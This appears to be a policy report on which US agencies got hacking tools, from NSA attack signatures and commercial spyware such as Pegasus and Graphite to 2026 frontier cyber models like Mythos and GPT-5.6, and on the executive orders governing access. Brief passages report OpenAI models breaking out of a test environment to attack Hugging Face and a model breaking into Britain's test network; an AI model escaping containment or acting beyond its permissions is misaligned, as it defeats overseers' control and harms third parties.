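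A signature for an attack on Ferry could be as simple as an incoming file name longer than 256 characters. The NSA collects signatures when it spies on foreign hackers and defends military networks. Under a plan that President Bush approved in January 2008, the NSA would adapt some of these signatures for EINSTEIN 3. Homeland Security would run the system and could send alerts to the NSA, but without the contents of people's messages.

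Starting in 2013, Homeland Security gave classified signatures to the internet companies that carried the agencies' traffic. Company staff with security clearances kept the signatures in secure facilities and used them to filter out malicious emails and divert requests for dangerous web addresses to a harmless server.

The NSA had good reasons for secrecy. Hackers who learn that a defender recognises their tool will change it, and they may work out how the NSA obtained it. A signature for a zero-day can also reveal the flaw itself. Anyone who reads the rule about Ferry's file names knows roughly where to look, so if the NSA was using the same flaw abroad, it would have to think hard about sharing the rule.

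Secrecy also made the signatures much less useful. An uncleared security officer at Veterans Affairs could benefit from the filter but could not see the pattern, search the department's own machines for it or pass it on to a private hospital. Each internet company needed cleared staff and secure facilities before it could take part, which slowed the programme. In January 2016 GAO found that only five of the 23 agencies required to use EINSTEIN were getting its blocking service.

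GAO also checked the signatures against 489 known flaws in five common programs and found some protection against 29 of them, about 6%. Classification can't explain that result, because those flaws were already public. More fundamentally, EINSTEIN could recognise only attacks that somebody had already described. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, found that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. EINSTEIN had not detected the intruders; the agency found them with other tools. Homeland Security then loaded the new signatures into EINSTEIN to search for further break-ins.

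### The FBI and the DEA

Police agencies had different suppliers, spyware companies that sell governments complete systems for secretly breaking into a phone, copying its messages and, in some cases, turning on its microphone. The best known of these systems is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

The FBI bought a Pegasus licence in 2018 and began testing the system in New Jersey the next year, the New York Times reported in 2022. The bureau paid about $5 million in all. The ordinary version could not attack American phone numbers, so NSO offered a version called Phantom that could. Lawyers at the FBI and the Justice Department spent two years discussing whether the FBI could lawfully use Phantom inside the country.

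The FBI came closer to using Pegasus than its director, Christopher Wray, first suggested when he told Congress the bureau had bought it for research. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) dates the FBI's pilot to late 2020 and the first half of 2021. Internal documents obtained by the Times show that officials were also drafting guidance for prosecutors then. The FBI dropped the plan in July 2021, the same month a group of newspapers published evidence that governments had used Pegasus against journalists and activists. The bureau says it never used Pegasus in an investigation. Its lawyers later told a court that it might still test and deploy similar tools.

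That November the Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist. A few days later a contractor called Riva Networks bought another NSO product, Landmark, which tracks phones, on behalf of an American agency. When the Times revealed the deal in 2023, the White House asked the FBI to find out which agency was involved, and it turned out to be the FBI itself. The bureau said Riva had used Landmark without its knowledge, and Wray cancelled the contract.

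The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) went further than the FBI. It had once looked at NSO's spyware but decided it was too expensive, according to emails that the news site Motherboard published in 2019. By 2022 it was using Graphite, a rival product from the Israeli company Paragon Solutions that can enter a phone without the owner clicking on anything. The DEA defended its use of lawful tools against foreign drug cartels, whose leaders are usually beyond the reach of a US search warrant. It did not respond when the public broadcaster NPR asked in 2026 whether it still had a contract for Graphite.

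### The test for banned spyware

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14093* on 27 March 2023. By then, officials had found or suspected commercial spyware on the devices of at least 50 US government employees abroad. The order bars agencies from using commercial spyware in operations if they determine that it poses either of two kinds of significant risk.

One ground is a risk to the government's own security. A product may fail on this ground if foreigners have used it to break into the computers of the government or its staff. It may also fail if the seller misuses the data it collects, reveals American secrets, or is controlled by a foreign government that spies on the United States.

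The other risk is abuse by foreign customers. One warning sign is that a foreign government has used the product, or another from the same seller, to intimidate journalists, dissidents or political opponents, or to track Americans without proper legal safeguards. Another is sales to governments that systematically repress their people. Agencies must consider whether the seller knew about such risks and whether it did anything to remove them, such as by cancelling contracts.

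The agency that wants the spyware applies the order's test itself, rather than checking a list of banned products. One of six senior officials must certify the result: the attorney general, the secretary of defence, the secretary of homeland security, the director of national intelligence, or the head of the CIA or the NSA. The agency must then notify the president's national security adviser and wait up to seven days. In extraordinary circumstances, one of the same six officials can waive a ban for up to a year.

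The order exempts testing and research, so it would have allowed the FBI to test Pegasus. It also exempts tools that the government builds for itself, because it covers only complete, commercially supplied software packages. So in practice it restricts police agencies that buy spyware much more than the NSA, which can write its own. An agency that used an AI model to write an intrusion tool would also seem to fall outside the order, unless the model itself counted as such a package.

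### ICE and Paragon

Homeland Security Investigations, the criminal investigations arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American branch in September 2024. 404 Media reported that the public description lists a "fully configured proprietary solution" with a licence, hardware and training, but doesn't name Graphite, Paragon's spyware.

The Biden White House stopped work on the contract on 8 October to check whether it complied with the order. The Trump administration lifted the hold at the end of August 2025, as the journalist Jack Poulson first reported in *ICE reactivated its $2 million contract with Israeli spyware firm Paragon*.

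In between, an American private equity firm, AE Industrial Partners, had bought Paragon, which weakened any objection that a foreign government might control it. But the evidence of abuse had grown. WhatsApp had found that Graphite customers had targeted about 90 of its users in various countries. In June 2025 researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, published forensic evidence of Graphite on the iPhones of at least two European journalists, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*. Paragon said it had ended its Italian contracts after the authorities there declined its help in finding out whether they had used Graphite against a journalist. The order tells agencies to consider a vendor's steps, such as cancelling a contract, so the test did not clearly rule Paragon out.

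ICE closed the contract on 20 January 2026. On 1 April its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress in a letter that he had approved a tool for use against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers who communicate through encrypted apps. Starks (2026) wrote in *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans* that ICE had acknowledged working with Paragon, but Lyons did not name the tool or its maker in the letter (ICE, 2026).

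Lyons also wrote that he had personally certified that the tool met the order's test. But the head of ICE is not one of the six officials who may certify a tool. Only the attorney general may delegate this, and only to the deputy attorney general. Unless the secretary of homeland security also certified the tool, ICE did not follow the order.

In May Homeland Security told NPR that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that bought it (*DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions*, 2026). The department would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through a third party or had another supplier. The lawmakers who had written to the department complained that it had not provided the documents they requested, according to the Office of Rep. Summer Lee. A lawsuit by 404 Media produced contract records with nearly everything blacked out.

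Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, asked ICE in July to explain its purchase of spyware, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*. In August, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked GAO to review all hacking by federal police agencies, including how they buy their tools and seek warrants. They noted that the government publishes annual reports on wiretaps but none on hacking. ICE therefore has, or recently had, a phone-hacking tool, but the public doesn't know which one, how often agents used it or whether they got warrants.

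### What decided each case

Homeland Security's network defenders received signatures for detecting attacks instead of exploits because they had no legal authority to enter foreign computers. Legal authority explains much less about which law enforcement agencies got hacking tools. The FBI could have asked judges for warrants to use Pegasus, although its lawyers were unsure what those warrants would allow. ICE had the same legal powers when one administration stopped its spyware contract as when the next revived it.

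Price had little effect on which agencies got hacking tools. It put the DEA off Pegasus, but $2 million for ICE and $5 million for the FBI are small sums for federal agencies. Cyber Command would have needed years to build the tools the NSA already had. Gates and Obama avoided that delay with an organisational decision that gave the command access to the NSA's tools without a separate judgement on each one.

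Secrecy affected the civilian defenders most. The law allowed them to have the NSA's signatures, and the NSA supplied some, but classification rules kept the signatures from many of the people who could have used them. Secrecy has instead helped ICE by protecting its access to hacking tools from scrutiny.

The suppliers' conduct probably influenced the FBI's decision about Pegasus, given the timing, and it was part of the legal test that the Biden White House applied to Paragon. But it can't explain why the Trump administration revived ICE's contract with Paragon, because the public evidence of abuse was stronger by then. Paragon's sale to an American owner may have helped, but political choice is the better explanation, especially since the same administration lifted sanctions in December 2025 on three people linked to Predator, another spyware product.

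There is no public evidence that officials in any of these cases compared what different agencies could do with the same tool. Even the 2023 order, which has the most detailed rules, covers only whether a product is safe for the government to use, not which agency needs it most.

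## Which US agencies received the new models in 2026, and when?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It did not release the model to the public but gave about 40 organisations access, and named only 12 of them. At least two of the others were federal agencies. Outsiders learned which ones mostly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, so the evidence is much firmer for some agencies than for others.

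The launch came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, meaning an unsafe supplier, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. On 2 March the Treasury announced it was ending all use of Claude, as Salcedo reported in *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says* (2026). The State Department moved its internal AI system from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026).

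Anthropic sued, and by mid-April it could do business with every part of the government except the Pentagon while the case continued, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Civilian agencies could therefore ask for Mythos. Although the Pentagon had decided to stop working with Anthropic, one of its agencies had the model within two weeks.

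### The first two weeks

CAISI, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, was probably the first agency to receive one of the new models. According to Gizmodo, Politico reported that CAISI had begun testing Mythos before Anthropic acknowledged that the model existed. These tests did little to protect federal networks directly.

The NSA had the model by 19 April, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this, citing two people. It also cited one person who said that use was spreading more widely within the Pentagon, whose lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, but later reporting supports the claim about the NSA. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that parts of the agency had lost the successor model, which implies that they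 previously had it. The claim about the rest of the Pentagon still depends on one unnamed person.

When Mythos launched, an Anthropic official said the company had been explaining the model's risks and benefits to CISA and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Two weeks later, CISA, the agency that banks and power companies look to for warnings, had no access to the model, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April.

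The Treasury sought access to Anthropic's Mythos even though it had just dropped the company as a supplier. In the week of the launch, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting about the model. PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reported that by 14 April the department's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, hoped to have it within days. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, but the Treasury was still negotiating on 21 April.

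An administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models. The official gave the Department of Energy as an example, saying it worries about a Chinese attack on the power grid and has no stake in an argument about weapons. The official also said that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic, but this referred to the company's products in general, so it doesn't prove that all of them had Mythos.

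### A "modified version" for everyone else

Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at OMB, emailed agencies that had asked whether they could use Mythos, the Miami Herald reported. He wrote that officials were working with AI companies, other firms and the intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He expected to tell them more in the coming weeks.

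Bloomberg obtained the email and reported on 16 April that the White House was working to give agencies access. The next day an OMB spokesperson denied that any such policy was under way, telling Nextgov/FCW that "OMB is not giving access to anything to agencies" (*OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, 2026).

The two statements don't strictly conflict, since Barbaccia had promised news but not access. But a department that had asked a yes-or-no question still had no answer. Nobody explained publicly what "modified" meant. It most likely meant a model with some of its hacking abilities blocked, much like the later Fable.

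The email also suggests that the intelligence agencies Barbaccia's office consulted helped shape the terms. If the NSA was one of them, an agency that already had Mythos was helping to decide what the others could have. That is sensible in one way, because the NSA knew the model and the civilian departments didn't. The arrangement also resembles the equities process, in which the NSA has a central role.

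### The technology chiefs' complaints

By early June, two months after the launch, many of the chief information officers (CIOs) who run large departments' computer systems were angry with ONCD, the White House cyber director's office. Five people described the trouble in Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). One spoke of a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic, and said CIOs had to watch private companies use the models while the White House arbitrarily blocked CIOs from doing so. Another said nobody had briefed them on Mythos. Anthropic itself had briefed federal CIOs in early May.

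Some CIOs wanted to know why they had no access, while others were more bothered that nobody had told them how they would use the model to scan their networks.

One of the five was more sympathetic to the White House and said ONCD had lobbied for wider access to frontier models in some cases, though perhaps not consistently. This person also thought Mythos would disappoint anyone who expected it to solve the problem alone, because a department would still have to confirm each flaw it flagged and decide what to do.

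Both accounts of ONCD can be true. The office could have argued for giving civilian agencies the model while stopping individual departments from making their own deals. A CIO who had heard nothing for two months would have noticed only the ban. ONCD did not respond to the reporters, so the reporting does not include its reasons. The complaint about ONCD's silence is the best supported, because several people made it and a US official soon made a similar one about CISA.

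By then, some CIOs had stopped waiting and were asking companies to tell them about flaws sooner and trying to automate more of their repairs. They would have needed to do both with or without Mythos.

### CISA gets the model

Meanwhile, senior officials were discussing having CISA run Mythos on behalf of all the departments. It would scan other agencies' networks for weaknesses, including flaws that an outsider could reach from the internet. A White House official said that CISA did not yet use the model but that its access was "imminent", according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026), published on 11 June.

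On 17 June, a US official and a second person said that CISA had full access to Mythos Preview, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The official said the access had come about a week earlier, which would be around 10 June, nine weeks after the launch and possibly while the earlier story was going to press. ONCD had still not told CISA how to use the model. By 7 July, CISA was auditing government code with it, anonymous sources told Stanciuc (2026) in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*.

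Central scanning fits CISA's existing power to hunt for intruders on civilian federal networks. It also means one skilled team could confirm the findings, rather than two dozen departments of very uneven ability. The drawback is that CISA decides what to scan, so a department's old payroll system may have to wait.

CISA also received a model that was no longer the newest. On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for organisations that already had the Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A few days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The ban did not cover the Preview, so CISA could keep using it.

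### Why CISA had to wait

The most obvious explanation is that CISA lacked the staff and leadership to use Mythos. It had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, had no permanent director, and had not replaced its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). A person familiar with the president's thinking said Trump associated CISA with Chris Krebs, the director who had called the 2020 election secure. Michael Daniel, Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, said the agency lacked "the bench strength" to help shape policy on the new models.

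All this explains well why CISA had little influence, but less well why it lacked access, since a handful of analysts can run a model and CISA still had many experienced people. When it got Mythos in June, it had the same acting director, Nick Andersen, and had only recently announced plans to hire about 300 people. Weakness may have made CISA slower to ask, or easier to ignore. It isn't public whether the agency formally requested the model in April, and Axios wrote at the time that it was unclear what part the turmoil played.

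Anthropic's choice of partners could explain the first few days. Its original list heavily favoured firms whose software others depend on. For later rounds, it gave priority to infrastructure providers, maintainers of important open-source software and safety testers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. A government office that protects other people's networks doesn't clearly belong to any of those groups.

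But there is no sign that Anthropic wanted to keep CISA out. It had briefed the agency by launch day and later briefed the departmental CIOs. It also had room for more organisations, adding about 150 in early June. CISA got access at around the same time, so it could conceivably have been part of that expansion. However, federal officials had been discussing CISA's access among themselves for weeks, and it was a White House official who told reporters that it was coming.

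The evidence for White House control is stronger. Barbaccia's email told agencies to wait for OMB and ONCD. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials negotiating with Anthropic for the civilian agencies as a group. The CIOs described a ban on agencies dealing with the company separately. CISA got the model within days of President Trump's June order on frontier AI, which gave the agency new work on flaws found by AI. Little else about CISA had changed by then.

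White House control also explains why some agencies got the models while others waited. CAISI had begun its tests before there was any public model for the White House to restrict, and the NSA is outside the civilian process that OMB and ONCD oversee. The agencies that had to go through that process were the ones that waited. This explanation isn't certain, because it relies heavily on anonymous, frustrated sources, and no public document orders Anthropic or CISA to hold off. But it fits the dates better than explanations based on CISA's staffing or Anthropic's list.

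### OpenAI's models

OpenAI let agencies apply for access to its models. On 21 April, it showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 people who defend federal networks. Government applicants went through the same vetting as companies, and OpenAI was also working to sign up state governments, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). On 30 April, OpenAI began offering the federal government a newer version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It did not say which agencies it had approved.

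At the White House's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June to partners that the government had approved, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The restriction lasted about two weeks, until GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July. Federal customers could use it a day later.

In late July, all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services gained access to several GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, the strongest, according to a source quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). The department got them through an ordinary office-software contract. The government had already cleared ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, to handle sensitive but unclassified information, so no one had to negotiate separately over the new models.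 Weeks before the rollout, OpenAI models including Sol had broken out of a test environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A health department whose CIO might have waited months for Mythos could thus give every clerk one of the most capable models in the world, though with its safeguards on. In August OpenAI divided its cyber programme, Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model, such as Sol, without the outer filters that screen requests, so that they can look for flaws, study malicious software and check repairs. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI has trained for hacking work.

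OpenAI then measured how often each version complied with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), ordinary Sol complied with 1.5% of them, Sol with Blue access with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, with 95.0%. Removing the filters barely helps with such requests because the general model has also been trained to refuse them. The test didn't measure the quality of the answers, and Blue is still useful for finding and fixing flaws. Blue would probably be enough to find the line in Ferry where the check is missing and test the repair, but an agency that wanted a full exploit would need Red.

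On 10 September OpenAI promised Blue at half the commercial price to any US federal, state, local or tribal government body that could verify its identity. These bodies may also request Red, but at full price and for work such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, negotiated the wider agreement, which runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028 and has no platform fee or minimum order.

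This was a large change for state governments. In April they were hoping for a place in a vetted programme, and by autumn even a county water office could get Blue if it proved its identity. CISA, which has national duties, got Mythos only after nine weeks and a White House discussion. The comparison slightly favours OpenAI, because Blue provides weaker access than CISA received.

There is no public information on which agencies, if any, have a Google model with its cyber safeguards off. Federal agencies have been able to buy Google's general Gemini models at a nominal price since 2025, and Google itself had access to Mythos under Project Glasswing.

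### Who had what by December

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". There were more than 100 of them, according to DW. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that they included government agencies. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department published the names, which is the biggest gap in the record. A few days later the government lifted the remaining controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

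The Treasury could well have been on that list. It had wanted Mythos since April, and in July it opened Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The Department of Energy could have been on it too. The only Energy laboratory that OpenAI names as a user, Lawrence Livermore, used ChatGPT to speed up a preliminary model for fusion research, which is unrelated to hacking.

Cyber Command's access can only be inferred. It shares so much with the NSA that at least some of its operators probably benefited from that agency's access, but the single source who described wider use at the Pentagon did not name Cyber Command. The evidence for the FBI is even weaker. The FBI belongs partly to the intelligence community, parts of which had Mythos by June, but the reports don't identify which of the community's 18 members had it.

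| Agency | What it had, and from when | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Mythos Preview for testing, before 7 April | Fairly firm: Politico, through Gizmodo |
| NSA | Mythos Preview by 19 April; Mythos 5 in June, until parts of the agency lost it | Firm: two anonymous sources in Axios, and later reporting by DiMolfetta |
| Other intelligence agencies | Mythos, by early June | Moderate: Washington Technology reported it but named no agencies |
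| Cyber Command | Possibly Mythos Preview, through the NSA or the wider Pentagon | Weak: inference, and one anonymous source in Axios who did not name it |
| CISA | A briefing by 7 April; full Mythos Preview from about 10 June | Firm: an Anthropic official for the briefing, two anonymous sources in Defense One for the model |
| Treasury | Sought Mythos from April; outcome unknown | Firm on the request, nothing on the outcome |
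| Energy | Interest in Mythos in April; ChatGPT at Lawrence Livermore | Weak on Mythos: one official in Axios. Firm on ChatGPT: OpenAI |
| FBI | Unknown | None |
| Health and Human Services | GPT-5.6 with safeguards for all staff, from late July | Fairly firm: one anonymous source in Nextgov/FCW, while OpenAI confirmed the general offer to agencies |
| State, local and tribal governments | Daybreak Blue for any verified body, under a policy announced on 10 September | Firm on the offer: OpenAI. Unknown how many use it |

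Even less public information exists about which agencies have the newest models. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification programmes, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but names no agencies among them. A department can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation, but it has to accept Anthropic's terms. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to watch for misuse, although some verified customers are exempt. A security officer might reasonably hesitate to accept this, because the data could include a list of the department's unrepaired flaws.

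OpenAI's September offer included GPT-6 Astra, and the GSA agreement covers ChatGPT models in general, so agencies can presumably buy GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, on the same terms and with its safeguards on. OpenAI has not disclosed which agencies have Daybreak Red or a version of GPT-6.2 like the one that broke into Britain's test network. It is also unclear whether CISA has moved to Mythos 5.2 or still runs the Preview it received in June.

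## Who in the US government decides now?

President Trump signed two documents in June 2026 that set the current rules. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June covers how the government identifies models that are unusually good at hacking, examines them and helps choose their first users. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) of 5 June covers AI in the armed forces, the spy agencies and other national security work.

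Neither document puts one official in charge of deciding which agencies get a model. The NSA's director decides which models need special handling, and White House officials, especially the national cyber director, have a say in most later decisions. The Commerce Department can use export controls to restrict a model's supply, as it did in June. The framework that should fill in the details has not been published.

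### Commerce against the spy agencies

In early May, the Commerce Department looked like the obvious agency to run testing. Its testing centre began in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI the next year. The department had assigned CAISI to lead evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, in coordination with the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. CAISI already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

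Three days later, CAISI removed the announcement from its website. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) cited a Washington Post report that attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House.

National security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to evaluate new models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, proposed a centre for this in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. His office was also developing a plan for the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quoted one person who called the dispute a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described pro-industry aides as a third faction.

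Both departments had a reasonable case. The intelligence agencies know a great deal about what a working exploit can do. CAISI had a head start in testing, and it also covered biological and chemical weapons, which the NSA doesn't specialise in. Uren concluded that the intelligence agencies should help assess models but shouldn't be in charge of the assessments.

Trump called off an order at the last minute in May. An earlier outline had asked companies for 90 days' access before public release (Defense One, 2026). David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, helped persuade Trump to wait. Sacks dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The text Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive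 Order on AI*, 2026).

The order favoured the national security side. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the testing arrangements and only have to consult Commerce. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the agencies carried out the order.

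This worried at least one Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI keep testing models alongside the NSA and keep publishing its findings as far as possible. He praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that published findings help American researchers and have exposed security holes in Chinese models.

Commerce lost the lead on testing but kept its power over exports, which may matter more. Within a fortnight, on 12 June, its export-control bureau issued the ban on foreign users that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center pointed out that the bureau acted before anyone could have set up the order's tests, apparently on a tip from another company.

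### What the executive order provides

The White House order requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified test of how well AI models hack, including a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, but must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

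The order is slightly unclear about what the director determines. On a strict reading, "such a determination" refers only to the threshold, and the order names nobody to judge whether a particular model passes it. Most commentators assume that the director also makes that judgment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official therefore sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. Other agencies only advise under the order, whereas the equities process for software flaws has a board that can outvote the NSA.

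The order also creates a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company can give "the Federal Government" access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order's only criteria for choosing them are that their early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

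It is unclear which agencies the order covers, because "the Federal Government" could mean a few testers at the NSA or every department with a use for the model. The order also does not restrict the 30 days to testing. It requires appropriate rules on confidentiality, security and use, so the framework could confine a model to a laboratory or allow an agency to use it on a real network. There is no rule on whether an agency has to give up the model after the 30 days.

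CISA's job is to help other organisations. Within 30 days, it had to issue directives and guidance that would speed up the defence of civilian federal networks, expand AI-assisted defensive services, and "facilitate access" to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". This help should reach federal departments, states, local governments and infrastructure operators, including small ones such as rural hospitals and community banks.

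The order also made the Treasury responsible for setting up Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. Many departments may only receive Gold Eagle's messages about what others found with a covered model.

### How NSPM-11 differs

The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) is much more urgent. It requires national security agencies to work closely with industry so that the most advanced frontier models become "broadly available to national security professionals without delay".

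Within 120 days, the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and the heads of departments with intelligence units had to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the best models from several companies. Where possible, agencies must share with other national security agencies the AI systems they customise or build for themselves. The Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the NSA and the director of national intelligence also had 120 days to start exchanging models for common missions. Contracts must stop suppliers from disabling systems the military depends on.

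CISA has no comparable instruction to speed up the use of frontier models. The agency could do a good deal of "facilitating" with ordinary security tools, such as malware scanners, without providing a frontier model to anyone. The order doesn't name an official to decide when such a model is appropriate. CISA must consult OMB, the national security adviser and the national cyber director on its directives and guidance, so an objection from the White House would probably stop the agency.

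The two documents have much the same legal force. Both are instructions from the president to his own officials, subject to existing law and available money, and no agency or company can go to court to enforce them. Neither can compel a developer to supply a model. The difference in wording matters more when officials disagree. An official who delays a model for the NSA has to explain how that fits with the words "without delay", but can delay one for Veterans Affairs by deciding that it isn't appropriate.

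A lack of money could widen the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order relies on existing funds and that it was unclear how the government would pay for more help to state and local authorities. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### Following one model through both documents

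Suppose an American company is finishing Kestrel, an imaginary model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. The company plans to keep the model on its own computers and sell access to it.

CAISI may see Kestrel first. If the company has a testing agreement with CAISI, the centre can examine the model before release, whatever happens under the order. That access is for evaluating Kestrel, and CAISI has no networks of its own that it could use the model to defend.

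The company then asks whether Kestrel is covered, and the NSA's director decides that it is. That decision requires classified tests, which the NSA would most likely run. The agency will therefore probably know what Kestrel can do before most of the government knows that the model exists. NSPM-11 gives the NSA a separate reason to ask for Kestrel for its own work.

Neither document settles whether the NSA could keep using the copy it tested. The order mentions rules on use, which suggests that some limits were intended. A company would have good reason to insist on them, since otherwise it would be giving away a hacking tool every time it submitted a model for testing. An NSA lawyer could reply that it makes little sense to leave a model idle when the president wants national security staff to have the best ones without delay. The more natural reading is that spying with Kestrel requires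 a separate agreement, but this depends on the unpublished framework.

The order gives Cyber Command no claim to Kestrel. It directs the Pentagon to prioritise defending its own networks and lets other Pentagon officials advise the NSA's director on covered models, but it doesn't entitle any of them to a model. Under NSPM-11, however, the command's claim is as strong as the NSA's. If the NSA adapted Kestrel for its own use, it would also have to share that version where possible. The CIA is in a similar position.

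The FBI's claim is stronger for some of its agents than for others. Its director received the memorandum, and the bureau belongs to the intelligence community, so its counterintelligence agents are clearly national security professionals. An agent who wants to use Kestrel to break into a fraudster's laptop fits that category less clearly. The order gives the FBI no claim to a model, but it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to hack.

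CISA helps to design the test, and its director advises on the result, so the agency should learn early how dangerous Kestrel is. But this role doesn't entitle CISA to scan any network with the model. It could try to use NSPM-11 instead, because the memorandum also covers agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role". Defending the federal government's civilian networks surely qualifies, but CISA would have to persuade the White House of that. The NSA wouldn't, because it is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

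The Treasury has a better practical case for access to these models than its usual work would suggest. It shares the lead on testing and runs Gold Eagle, which can hardly find flaws at scale without a strong model. The White House (2026) described Gold Eagle as using frontier AI when it announced the launch, and a senior official told The Record that this would include closed models such as Mythos. Treasury staff may not operate the models themselves, since partner agencies and companies could do the scanning.

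Oddly, the order on cyber defence, which is meant to protect infrastructure, assigns no role to the Department of Energy, even though the department worries about attacks on the power grid. NSPM-11, which covers intelligence and the military, gives it several roles, including in the model exchange. If Energy wants Kestrel to protect the grid, it has a stronger claim under NSPM-11 than under the order.

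Neither document gives Veterans Affairs a special claim, despite its size and the medical records it holds. It can ask CISA for help, hope to become a trusted partner, or wait until the company sells Kestrel to everyone. A rural hospital has roughly the same options, though the order does mention rural hospitals as an example of whom CISA should help.

If the company published Kestrel's weights, the numbers that make the model work, any department or criminal with enough computing power could download and run it on the day of release. The administration has left such open-weight models out of the framework.

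### The August framework

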